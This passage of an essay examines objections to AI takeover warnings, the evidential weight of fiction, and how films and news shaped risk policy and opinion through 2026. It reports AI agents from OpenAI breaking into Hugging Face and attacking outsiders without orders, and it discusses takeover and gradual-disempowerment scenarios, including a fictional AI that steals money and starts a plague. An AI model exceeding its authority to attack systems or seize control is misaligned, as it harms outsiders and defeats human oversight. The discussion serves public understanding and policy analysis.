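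Chiang may be right about where the image came from, but his comparison also gives a reason to worry. Cigarette companies went on promoting their product long after they learned that it killed people, though hardly anyone who worked for them wanted customers to die. If an organization of ordinary people can do that much harm in pursuit of a narrow goal, a machine that such an organization has trained to raise a score might do the same. Optimists who expect a superintelligence to grow wiser and kinder with age are also projecting human traits onto a machine.

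Other critics compare the warnings to religion. Newport writes that the AI companies are trying to summon "a digital God" and "an AI messiah." In 2023 the Washington Post quoted critics who said that claims about extinction "sound closer to a religion than research." The warnings do resemble religion in that both involve a being of immense power, a coming paradise or apocalypse, and a small group who say they can see it approaching.

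Newport uses the comparison mainly to explain the companies' recklessness. He argues that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about the damage they cause. He compares the test that led to OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face to putting a fleet of experimental cars on the highway and hoping that one wins a contest before it crashes. This criticism could be right whether or not superintelligence is possible.

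The comparison is weaker as evidence against the danger. Every prophecy of human extinction so far has failed, but nobody would be left to record one that came true, so the record would contain only failures however likely extinction was. Failed prophecies do give good reason to distrust people who name a date with great confidence. It is useful to ask any forecaster what would change their mind, and whether they said so before the date arrived.

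### The charge that fear is marketing

The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) that the AI industry imposed the story of machines that destroy humanity. By his account, the companies drew on a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines and cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. Describing the technology as dangerous flatters these men, because it implies that only a genius could build it.

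In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander describes three motives that people attribute to AI companies that warn about AI's dangers. Some think the warnings advertise the product, since software capable of killing everyone should also be capable of routine office work. Others think the companies want to draw attention away from complaints about plagiarism and water use. The most popular theory is regulatory capture, in which companies get rules written to suit themselves. If governments decide AI is too dangerous for most people to build, they may allow only a few large, well-connected companies to build it.

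Alexander answers that many of the people giving the warnings have no company to promote, or gave up money to speak. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticize the company. Yann LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, says he isn't worried. Alexander also cites the 62-page record of a 2013 discussion about the dangers of superintelligence between Dario Amodei, Yudkowsky and others. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Amodei did not work in the technology industry.

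This evidence makes a deliberate plot very unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against Ball's view that the industry's leaders have come to believe their own myth. Newport also thinks they are sincere. The more he talks to people connected to the companies, the more he believes that ideas about the future, rather than money, drive their irresponsible behavior. Even if nobody at a company is lying, commercial interests could still influence which dangers it talks about and which laws it supports.

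Swoboda and colleagues examine whether fear of extinction brings in investment. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. ChatGPT could also explain the rise in fear. They add that tobacco and energy executives have usually played down the risks of their products, because admitting to risks invites regulation. An AI company that wants to avoid regulation would therefore be taking an odd risk by saying its product might kill everyone.

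Regulatory capture is harder to rule out in general, because the risk depends on the rule. If a safety law cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with billions in revenue could easily pay, but a start-up might have to close. A law that applied only to the largest developers would not have this effect. Critics can therefore check each proposal for signs of capture without knowing its supporters' motives.

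A company's self-interest is a good reason to give its word less weight, but it is weak evidence about whether the danger is real. Smoke alarm manufacturers profit from the fear of fire, and fire is still dangerous. The arguments for and against the takeover scenarios are public, so people can examine them without trusting anyone who works for an AI company.

### The charge of distraction

In June 2023 the journal Nature published an editorial that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Meredith Whittaker, who heads the messaging service Signal, made the same complaint in November 2025. She said that "science-fiction scenarios" were distracting the public while three or four companies gained unprecedented power (quoted in El Louadi).

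Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated the dangers of AI. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

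The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings, in points on each scale. An asterisk marks changes that were still statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests they ran.

| What people rated | First experiment (3,000 people) | Second experiment (3,000) | Third experiment (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm, 1 to 5 | +0.28* | Not measured | +0.25* |
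| AI's capability of causing immediate harm, 1 to 5 | +0.18* | Not measured | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential risks without consistently making them less worried about immediate ones. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, which looks like distraction. But the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger third experiment found no such drop. People in all groups of that experiment also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

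Hoes announced the results in a post that called existential risks "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the study, objects to the phrase but also finds it reassuring, because if Hoes had any bias, it was probably against the people her results helped.

The experiments have an important limit, because they measured what individuals worry about after reading five headlines once. A person can easily worry about two dangers at once, but a parliamentary committee that holds ten hearings a year has to divide them between the two. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms. The paper concludes that the experiments count against a simple theory of distraction among individuals, but leave open what happens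 to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present ones.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct an argument about how talk of extinction affects institutions. According to this argument, such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, encourages companies to talk about the future, and leads politicians to write laws about machines that don't exist yet. For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it takes attention away from present harms.

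They find little support for the argument. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes, then vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, the company's head called them unacceptable and took the feature offline, because the embarrassment was immediate.

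The evidence Swoboda and colleagues use is mostly American and from 2023 and 2024, and nobody knows what politicians would have done if they had never heard of superintelligence. One of the coauthors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter, so readers who discount warnings from AI companies have a similar reason to discount this analysis. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some choices involve a real trade-off. For example, removing prejudiced text from training data may make a model fairer but do nothing to prevent a takeover.

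Some critics also argue that the real danger comes from foolish, careless or malicious people, so governments should focus on them rather than on superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues reply that this argument is uninformative if every bad decision about AI counts as human folly. Giving a machine too much power would also be folly, and preventing it would require studying how such a machine might behave.

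### Whether resembling fiction makes a scenario unlikely

The remaining objection, and the simplest, is that takeover scenarios resemble films and are therefore unlikely to come true. Yudkowsky criticized the closely related fallacy of drawing conclusions about the real world from fiction in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007).

Yudkowsky thought people used films as evidence even though they knew the events were invented. Viewers of *Terminator 2* did not take shelter on August 29, 1997, the date the film gives for its nuclear war. But when he suggested that someone might build a very intelligent machine, people would ask whether that hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if the film described a real case. He caught himself doing something similar. When someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence that connecting a brain to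 a computer would not help much, he objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, before realizing that he was arguing about a fictional person.

Stories are poor evidence partly because a novelist has to pick one possibility, while a forecaster can give a 30 percent chance to one weapon and 20 percent to another. The novelist picks what makes a good scene, and readers remember that scene instead of the alternatives.

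The existence of a film therefore says very little about whether its plot could happen, and this applies to skeptics as much as to believers. Imagine 1,000 worlds like ours, of which AI will take over 50, or 5 percent. People enjoy stories about rebellious machines whether or not real machines are dangerous, so suppose that 90 percent of each kind of world produces such films. That gives 45 dangerous worlds with films and 855 safe ones. Someone who lives in a world with films should estimate the danger at

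45 ÷ (45 + 855) = 0.05, or 5 percent.

The estimate has not moved. It would fall only if people in dangerous worlds were less likely to make such films than people in safe ones, and it's hard to see why they would be. Real danger might even lead to a few more films, because writers listen to worried scientists, and that would raise the estimate slightly.

A better version of the objection concerns fiction's influence on experts. Suppose a woman puts the chance of a takeover at 1 percent based on the arguments, then raises it to 5 percent only because so many AI researchers are worried. If she learns that they all grew up on the same novels and would have been worried whatever the evidence, she should go back to 1 percent, because their worry gives her no evidence about the risk.

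To use this argument, critics have to show that the novels persuaded people. The early history is mixed. Turing borrowed his ending from *Erewhon*, but Wiener relied on a checkers program, and Good said that his work on neural networks had moved him to write. Fiction may also have influenced the skeptics, since someone who first met the idea in a film like *The Terminator* may find it silly for that reason alone.

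### When something sounds absurd

Pinker's word "preposterous" expresses a judgment that people often make before they look at the evidence. The absurdity heuristic is the habit of treating a claim as unlikely because it doesn't resemble the way the world normally works. It is usually a good habit, because nobody has time to investigate every advertisement for a perpetual motion machine.

Judging a claim by how absurd it sounds can also go badly wrong. In *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, Alexander asks how to avoid being the man who hears about evolution, finds it absurd that monkeys could turn into people, and refuses to think about it further. Yudkowsky's answer is that people should override surface impressions when they understand the underlying laws or have good indirect evidence, and that these impressions are unreliable in areas that change quickly. For example, anyone who knows the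 densities of the gases can predict that a helium balloon will rise, although nearly everything else falls. In 1913 the radio pioneer Lee de Forest was on trial for fraud, partly because he had told investors that radio would soon carry the human voice across the Atlantic, which it did in 1915.

Stories like de Forest's prove less than they seem to, because people remember the absurd-sounding ideas that came true and forget the rest. If experts called 1,000 predictions absurd and ten came true, the experts were right 99 percent of the time, even if people remember only the ten mistakes. Sounding absurd is therefore some evidence against a claim, but it is weaker evidence in a field where AI went from failing to count trophies on a table to proving the Riemann hypothesis in a few years.

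The philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the more unlikely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers warned that cold weather could damage the seals in its booster rockets, but managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's engineers put the actual risk at about one in 100.

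Price suggests the safety record of airlines, about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very rough upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could wipe out humanity. Even if a critic is right 99 percent of the time when calling something absurd, a remaining 1 percent chance of extinction would be 100,000 times that limit. The comparison is crude, since flights are repeated and superintelligence may arrive only once. It still shows that a feeling of absurdity, even a reliable one, is not enough to settle the matter.

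Price considers the objection that such reasoning would let anyone block anything by inventing a terrible enough disaster. He replies that the probabilities some leading scientists give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is a fair reply to people who haven't looked at the evidence, but it would not persuade someone who has and thinks those scientists are badly wrong.

### The persuasive power of detail

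A scenario can also seem more likely than it is. The probability that two things both happen can't be higher than the probability of either one, but people often judge it to be higher when the two make a good story. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman tested whether it affects forecasts.

In April 1982 researchers asked one group of students how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The second group's average estimate was higher, at 3.1 percent against 2.2 percent, even though the first question covered floods with any cause, including earthquakes.

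Professional forecasters made the same mistake at a conference in Istanbul that July. On average, one group gave a 0.14 percent chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the next year. Another group gave a 0.47 percent chance that Russia would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people naturally ask how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred, and that this higher number raises their estimate of the two happening together.

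Detailed AI scenarios invite the same mistake. In *Burdensome Details* (2007), Yudkowsky warned about futurists whose stories contain many unsupported claims. He imagined one who describes an arms race that begins when China rejects an international agreement, and asked how the futurist knew it would be China. *AI 2027* (2025) also gives China a major role. That is reasonable in a story about AI rivalry, but it is another detail that has to turn out as described.

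Suppose a takeover story has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. Every step sounds likely, but the chance that they all happen is only about 11 percent. The overall chance of a takeover also depends on other stories that may have the same ending. The table adds four more ten-step stories.

| What could lead to a takeover | Calculation | Chance of a takeover |
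|---|---|---|
| One ten-step story | 0.8¹⁰ | 11% |
| Five independent stories | 1 − (1 − 0.8¹⁰)⁵ | 43% |
| Five stories that share their first five steps and are independent after that | 0.8⁵ × [1 − (1 − 0.8⁵)⁵] | 28% |

The last row is the most realistic, because almost every takeover story requires somebody to build a very powerful system with bad goals. The total in that row can't exceed 0.8⁵, or 33 percent, no matter how many endings a writer invents, because that is the chance that the shared steps happen. Critics of AI scenarios therefore achieve more by attacking a shared step, such as the arrival of superintelligence, than by showing that the chemical spray wouldn't work, which rules out only one ending.

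For the same reason, a detail that comes true gives a story only limited support. Yudkowsky and Soares imagined an AI system, Sable, that could prove the Riemann hypothesis, and a little over a year after their book came out, AI helped to prove it. That makes powerful AI easier to believe in, but it is hardly any evidence that such a system would steal money or start a plague.

Vivid examples can also make one danger seem more important than others. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study, a humanities scholar says that books by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark contain "wonderful stories". These make superintelligence easy to talk about, but the scholar adds that this doesn't show where the greatest risk lies. The 2023 survey of AI researchers may show the same effect, since the median estimate was higher when the question named a cause.

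Tversky and Kahneman also found that thinking in scenarios can make some outcomes seem too unlikely. The failure of a careful plan, which could happen in many unlikely ways, can seem less likely than its success, which needs a series of likely steps, even when the two are equally probable. Pessimists tend to see safety as the careful plan, which could fail in ways nobody has thought of, while many of their critics see the takeover as the plan, which would fail if people interrupted it at any point. Which description fits better depends largely on whether people could recover from an early failure, as LeCun expects, or would lose control for good the first time, as Yampolskiy fears.

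## How have films, novels and news shaped which risks are taken seriously?

A film is poor evidence about what machines will do, but it can still change what a president asks about. We can credit a story with changing policy only if someone with power saw or read it, acted because of it, and did something that was not already about to happen. The four best-known cases meet this test to very different degrees.

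### Four stories and four policies

In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager looking for computer games dials into a military computer and almost starts a nuclear war. Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David the weekend it opened. The journalist Fred Kaplan recounts in *Dark Territory* (2016) that Reagan described the plot at a White House meeting a few days later and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen. A week later, Vessey told him the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. The reviews that followed led to a directive on computer security, which Reagan signed in September 1984.

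This is strong evidence, because named people connect the film to the directive. But experts already knew about the problem. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had warned in 1967 about break-ins through networks, and the screenwriters had consulted him. The Pentagon already had a computer security center. The film explains why the president took up the subject in 1983 better than it explains why the government eventually acted. The directive also dealt only with people breaking into computers, whereas the computer in the film is dangerous mainly because it controls the missiles and can't tell a game from a war.

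There is moderate evidence that Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event* (1997), about an attack on New York with an engineered virus, influenced American biodefense policy. Bill Clinton read it and asked officials whether such an attack was possible, as Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad describe in *Germs* (2001). In spring 1998 he discussed the danger with a group of scientists, and in June he asked Congress for nearly $300 million more for biodefense, including a stockpile of medicines. But a Japanese cult had released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, inspectors had uncovered an Iraqi germ weapons program, and Congress had been paying to prepare cities for such attacks since 1996. The novel seems to have increased a concern Clinton already had.

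About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear war that destroys Kansas City, on November 20, 1983. Reagan had seen it in October and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". The entry is weak evidence that the film led to the treaty he signed with the Soviet Union in 1987, which eliminated a whole class of nuclear missiles. Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons long before the film, and Mikhail Gorbachev came to power between the film and the treaty. The film's director, Nicholas Meyer, has dismissed as a myth a grateful telegram that Reagan supposedly sent him, though people who credit the film often mention it. William Adams and colleagues surveyed Americans just before and just after the broadcast and found almost no shift in their opinions.

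The most recent case is also the weakest. In 2023, Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain is an AI system called the Entity, which sinks a submarine. That October, he signed an executive order that required developers of the largest AI models to share safety test results with the government. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about. But Biden had met AI experts in June, and leading companies had agreed to voluntary safety measures at the White House in July. Reed's remark also doesn't link the film to any specific part of the order, which ran to more than a hundred pages.

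### How asteroids stopped being funny

For years, astronomers who warned that an asteroid could end civilization complained of a "giggle factor". Officials and reporters found the subject funny, and it had appeared mostly in low-budget films. The astronomers eventually persuaded them to take the risk seriously. Their experience is the closest parallel to the dismissal of AI takeover as science fiction.

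The physical evidence for the asteroid risk came first. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs, because they had found a thin layer of iridium, a metal rare on Earth's surface and common in asteroids, in rock of the right age. In 1991 other researchers identified the crater, about 180 kilometers wide, under the coast of Mexico. A near miss in 1989 had already led Congress to ask NASA for a study. The resulting report, in 1992, proposed the Spaceguard Survey, a network of six telescopes to find nearly all the large asteroids whose orbits come near Earth's. The team took the name from a project in Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Rendezvous with Rama* (1973). Congress did not pay for the network, which would have cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run.

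In July 1994 more than twenty fragments of a comet, Shoemaker–Levy 9, hit Jupiter. Astronomers had predicted the collision more than a year ahead, so telescopes around the world were watching. Some fragments left dark marks about as wide as Earth. While fragments were still falling, a House committee voted to have NASA plan a ten-year catalog of large objects that might hit Earth. But NASA kept spending only about a million dollars a year on the search.

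NASA increased its spending on asteroid searches in 1998. In March, astronomers announced that a mile-wide asteroid might come dangerously close to Earth in 2028, then ruled out a collision a day later using old photographs. *Deep Impact*, a film about a comet on course for Earth, opened on May 8. At a House hearing on May 21, NASA committed to finding 90 percent of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometer wide within ten years, and raised its spending to about $3 million a year. *Armageddon*, in which oil drillers blow up an asteroid, opened on July 1.

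*Armageddon* therefore can't have caused the commitment. *Deep Impact* might have helped, but it had been in theaters for less than two weeks, and the House had wanted a catalog since 1994. The films probably made it easier for politicians to defend a decision that scientists had prepared. Funding remained small, though. *Armageddon* cost about $140 million, enough to pay for NASA's search at the new rate for more than forty years. NASA reached its target around 2011, a few years late.

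People seem to have started taking asteroid risk seriously because of the combination of a crater, a collision they could watch, and a cheap first step, which was to search with telescopes. The search threatened nobody's business and could show that there was nothing to fear. Once astronomers had counted the asteroids, they could estimate how often one of a given size should hit Earth.

Warnings about AI have less of this support. The break-ins of July 2026 showed publicly that agents can attack outsiders without orders. But while a comet obeys the same physics at Jupiter as at Earth, nobody knows how well a hacking agent's behavior predicts how a superintelligence would behave. There is also no count of past cases. Testing models is fairly cheap, but slowing their development would cost some of the world's richest companies a great deal.

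Fiction can also influence which remedies people consider. Felicity Mellor argues in *Colliding Worlds* (2007) that stories of technological rescue brought astronomers together with weapons scientists, who were looking for new uses for nuclear warheads after the Cold War. Bombs save the world in both 1998 films, but the policy of surveying the sky is what reduced the uncertainty.

### What research on AI stories has found

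Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal carried out the best-known survey of how people respond to stories about AI. In *"Scary Robots"* (2019), they described eight common narratives to a representative sample of more than 1,000 people in the United Kingdom and asked how each made them feel. The narratives form four pairs, each consisting of a hope and a corresponding fear.

| Hope | Matching fear |
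|---|---|
| AI helps people live much longer | People lose their humanity in the attempt |
| AI frees people from work | People become unnecessary |
| AI satisfies every desire | People prefer machines to each other |
| AI gives its owners power over enemies | The machines turn on people |

Only two of the eight, longer life and freedom from work, made people more excited than concerned. A quarter of respondents thought AI meant robots. Many felt they had no influence over how AI developed, either because they blamed the power of companies or governments or because they thought technology simply takes its course.

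One survey can't show that films produced the answer about robots, though they seem to have. Someone who fears an uprising may have got the fear from *The Terminator*, or may enjoy the film because the idea already frightened them. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter had the same difficulty in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018). Americans who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons, but a brief reminder of such films made no clear difference to the public as a whole. Lifelong exposure might have an effect that a brief reminder doesn't, or people who watch more of these films might have differed from other people from the start.

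The stories that influence governments most may be those that present AI as inevitable or as a race, rather than those about robots. In *Talking AI into Being* (2022), Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach compared the official AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. All four presented AI as an inevitable and enormous change that the country had to join in time. Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that describing AI development as a race could cause harm, because governments that believe in the race will cut corners to win it. The race story is also easy to follow, since it has rivals and a finish line, and it can make caution look like losing.

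### Dangers without a plot

A gradual takeover has no villain or final battle, so it probably gets less attention than a robot uprising. Some stories do depict one. In the Pixar film *WALL-E* (2008), people live on a spaceship where machines do everything for them, and they have forgotten how to do much for themselves. But the plot still depends on an autopilot that refuses to obey.

The film *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) compressed decades of climate change into a freeze that takes days. Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed Americans a few weeks after it opened and found that people who had seen it were more worried about global warming than people who had not. Only about a tenth of adults had seen it in theaters, so it could do little to change national opinion.

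Dangers without a gripping plot, such as job losses, can still worry people who can imagine being affected. Gallup (2026) found that 79 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73 percent in 2025. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll released on September 30, 52 percent were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent were more worried about AI agents acting on their own, as rebellious machines do in films.

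A danger that is both undramatic and impersonal is harder to notice. People notice when they lose a job, but they may not notice that their vote matters less because the government no longer needs their taxes. The Quinnipiac question didn't offer this kind of danger as an option, so its results don't measure how many people worry about it. Lost jobs are also an early part of the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, so the public may be worried about that part without having heard of the rest.

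### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

News coverage in September 2026 put human extinction at the center of American politics for several weeks, which no film about AI had done. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced his resignation in a long thread on X. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake for civilization, while Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

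Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, publicly agreed, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10 percent within a decade and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that employees at AI companies tended to be more worried the more senior they were.

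Researchers in AI Impacts' 2022 survey had already given a number similar to Hubinger's for loss of control, and others had resigned with dire warnings before. Nolan thinks Coxon's warning got more attention because people still working at the company confirmed it. It also helped that readers could connect the warning to a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents two months earlier. OpenAI also announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on the same day as Coxon's thread. With so much happening at once, nobody can say how much attention the thread would have received in a quieter month.

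Johnston (2026) reports in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that the thread had 173 million views by September 25. CBS, the BBC and the Guardian covered the story. On September 12 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon expressed similar views.

### The backlash

President Trump answered on September 14 with six posts on his social network. *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP published by RTL Today, quotes his summary of the supposed hoax, which was that AI would destroy the world and that "Robots will be marching into our Cities". He compared the warnings to those about climate change and called opponents of AI and data centers traitors. The same day he phoned a technology conference in Los Angeles and told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over," Basu (2026) reports in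 *I am the Hoax Buster*.

Hubinger had written about AI killing everyone, and Marks about models that hacked into companies. President Trump instead described the plot of a film. Marching robots are easier to laugh at than a stolen password, so the image helped him dismiss the danger, although it may earlier have helped people imagine it.

His allies instead saw an organized campaign. David Sacks, an influential adviser to Trump on AI, had blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", and he and his podcast cohosts suggested that the alarm was coordinated and timed for the election. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members work on AI safety or fund it. The White House reposted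 a message from a Pentagon account calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism".

To find out who was promoting the backlash, Johnston collected more than 10,000 posts from X and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a cult or AI safety a left-wing cause. All nine became much more common after Coxon resigned. Many of the most active accounts belonged to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, political groups that the AI industry supports, and Sacks's podcast. Others belonged to commentators with no known ties to the industry, including a few on the left who consider the warnings hype.

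This is good evidence that people with money at stake helped spread the backlash, but weaker evidence that anyone coordinated it, since people reacting to the same news will post at the same time without any plan. Johnston searched for accounts attacking AI safety, so his collection cannot show how ordinary users reacted. He also takes a side, though he admits that well-funded groups promote the warnings too.

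### Opinion before and after

The polls seem to show a jump in fear. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports the figure from before Coxon's thread, which comes from a YouGov survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News. The Russian state agency Sputnik gives the fullest account of a poll that Public First ran for Politico within a week of the thread, in *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026). Quinnipiac's poll came two weeks later.

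| Poll | Date | What people said |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov for Yahoo News | October 2025 | 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity |
| Public First for Politico | September 13–15, 2026 | 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity |
| Quinnipiac | Released September 30, 2026 | 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival |

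But each row's question is easier to agree with than the one before. Someone who thinks extinction has a 10 percent chance would not call it likely, might call it a moderate risk, and would certainly be concerned, so the figures could rise from 53 to 73 percent without anyone changing their mind.

Comparing answers to the same question is safer. Quinnipiac asked in March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the share who said more harm changed little, standing at 53 percent in September. The Pew Research Center (2026) has asked every year since 2021 whether people are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared, and was still 52 percent in June 2026. Neither question is about extinction, so fear of extinction may have grown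 more than these results suggest.

The news may have mainly changed how much people thought about AI. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research that suggests the subject gained more public attention in one week of September than in the whole previous year. Political scientists call this agenda-setting, meaning that coverage influences which subjects people consider important more than what they think about them. *The Day After* may have worked in the same way. Even so, the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities in late October, according to *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026).

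Opinion has also become more partisan. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. Nearly all of the gap comes from the change among liberals, which is a reason to doubt that Trump's posts explain it.

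Large majorities want some restraint on AI development. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research in which 64 percent said that AI was developing too fast. Support for a pause in building more advanced systems was lower, at 48 percent in the Politico poll, with 31 percent opposed. The public was closely divided between safety and staying ahead of other countries, with 43 percent willing to fall behind and 37 percent willing to accept the risk.

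### What companies and Congress did next

Much of what followed Coxon's resignation had begun earlier. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed a letter in July asking for ways to slow down automated AI development, so Amodei, Altman and Musk were endorsing an idea their own staff had already proposed. Microsoft published a draft code on September 14 that would keep its models subordinate to people, but it had probably been working on it before September 8. The thread may still have affected the timing, because an executive who wants to slow down risks less when rivals are under the same pressure.

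The proposals became more specific in the following months. On November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). The suggested measure was how well a model predicts text. Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures on that measure, but objected that it misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

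Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) counts three major AI proposals in Congress by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. None of the three is law, and only the SAFE AI Act is reported to have a Republican backer.

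Coxon's warning may have led to these bills, but other explanations fit the order of events equally well. The July break-ins had already alarmed people, and data centers had become a major issue in the midterm elections for reasons unrelated to extinction, such as their demand for electricity. A sponsor's account of what changed their mind would be better evidence than the timing, just as Reagan's question to General Vessey is better evidence of the influence of *WarGames* than the date of his directive.
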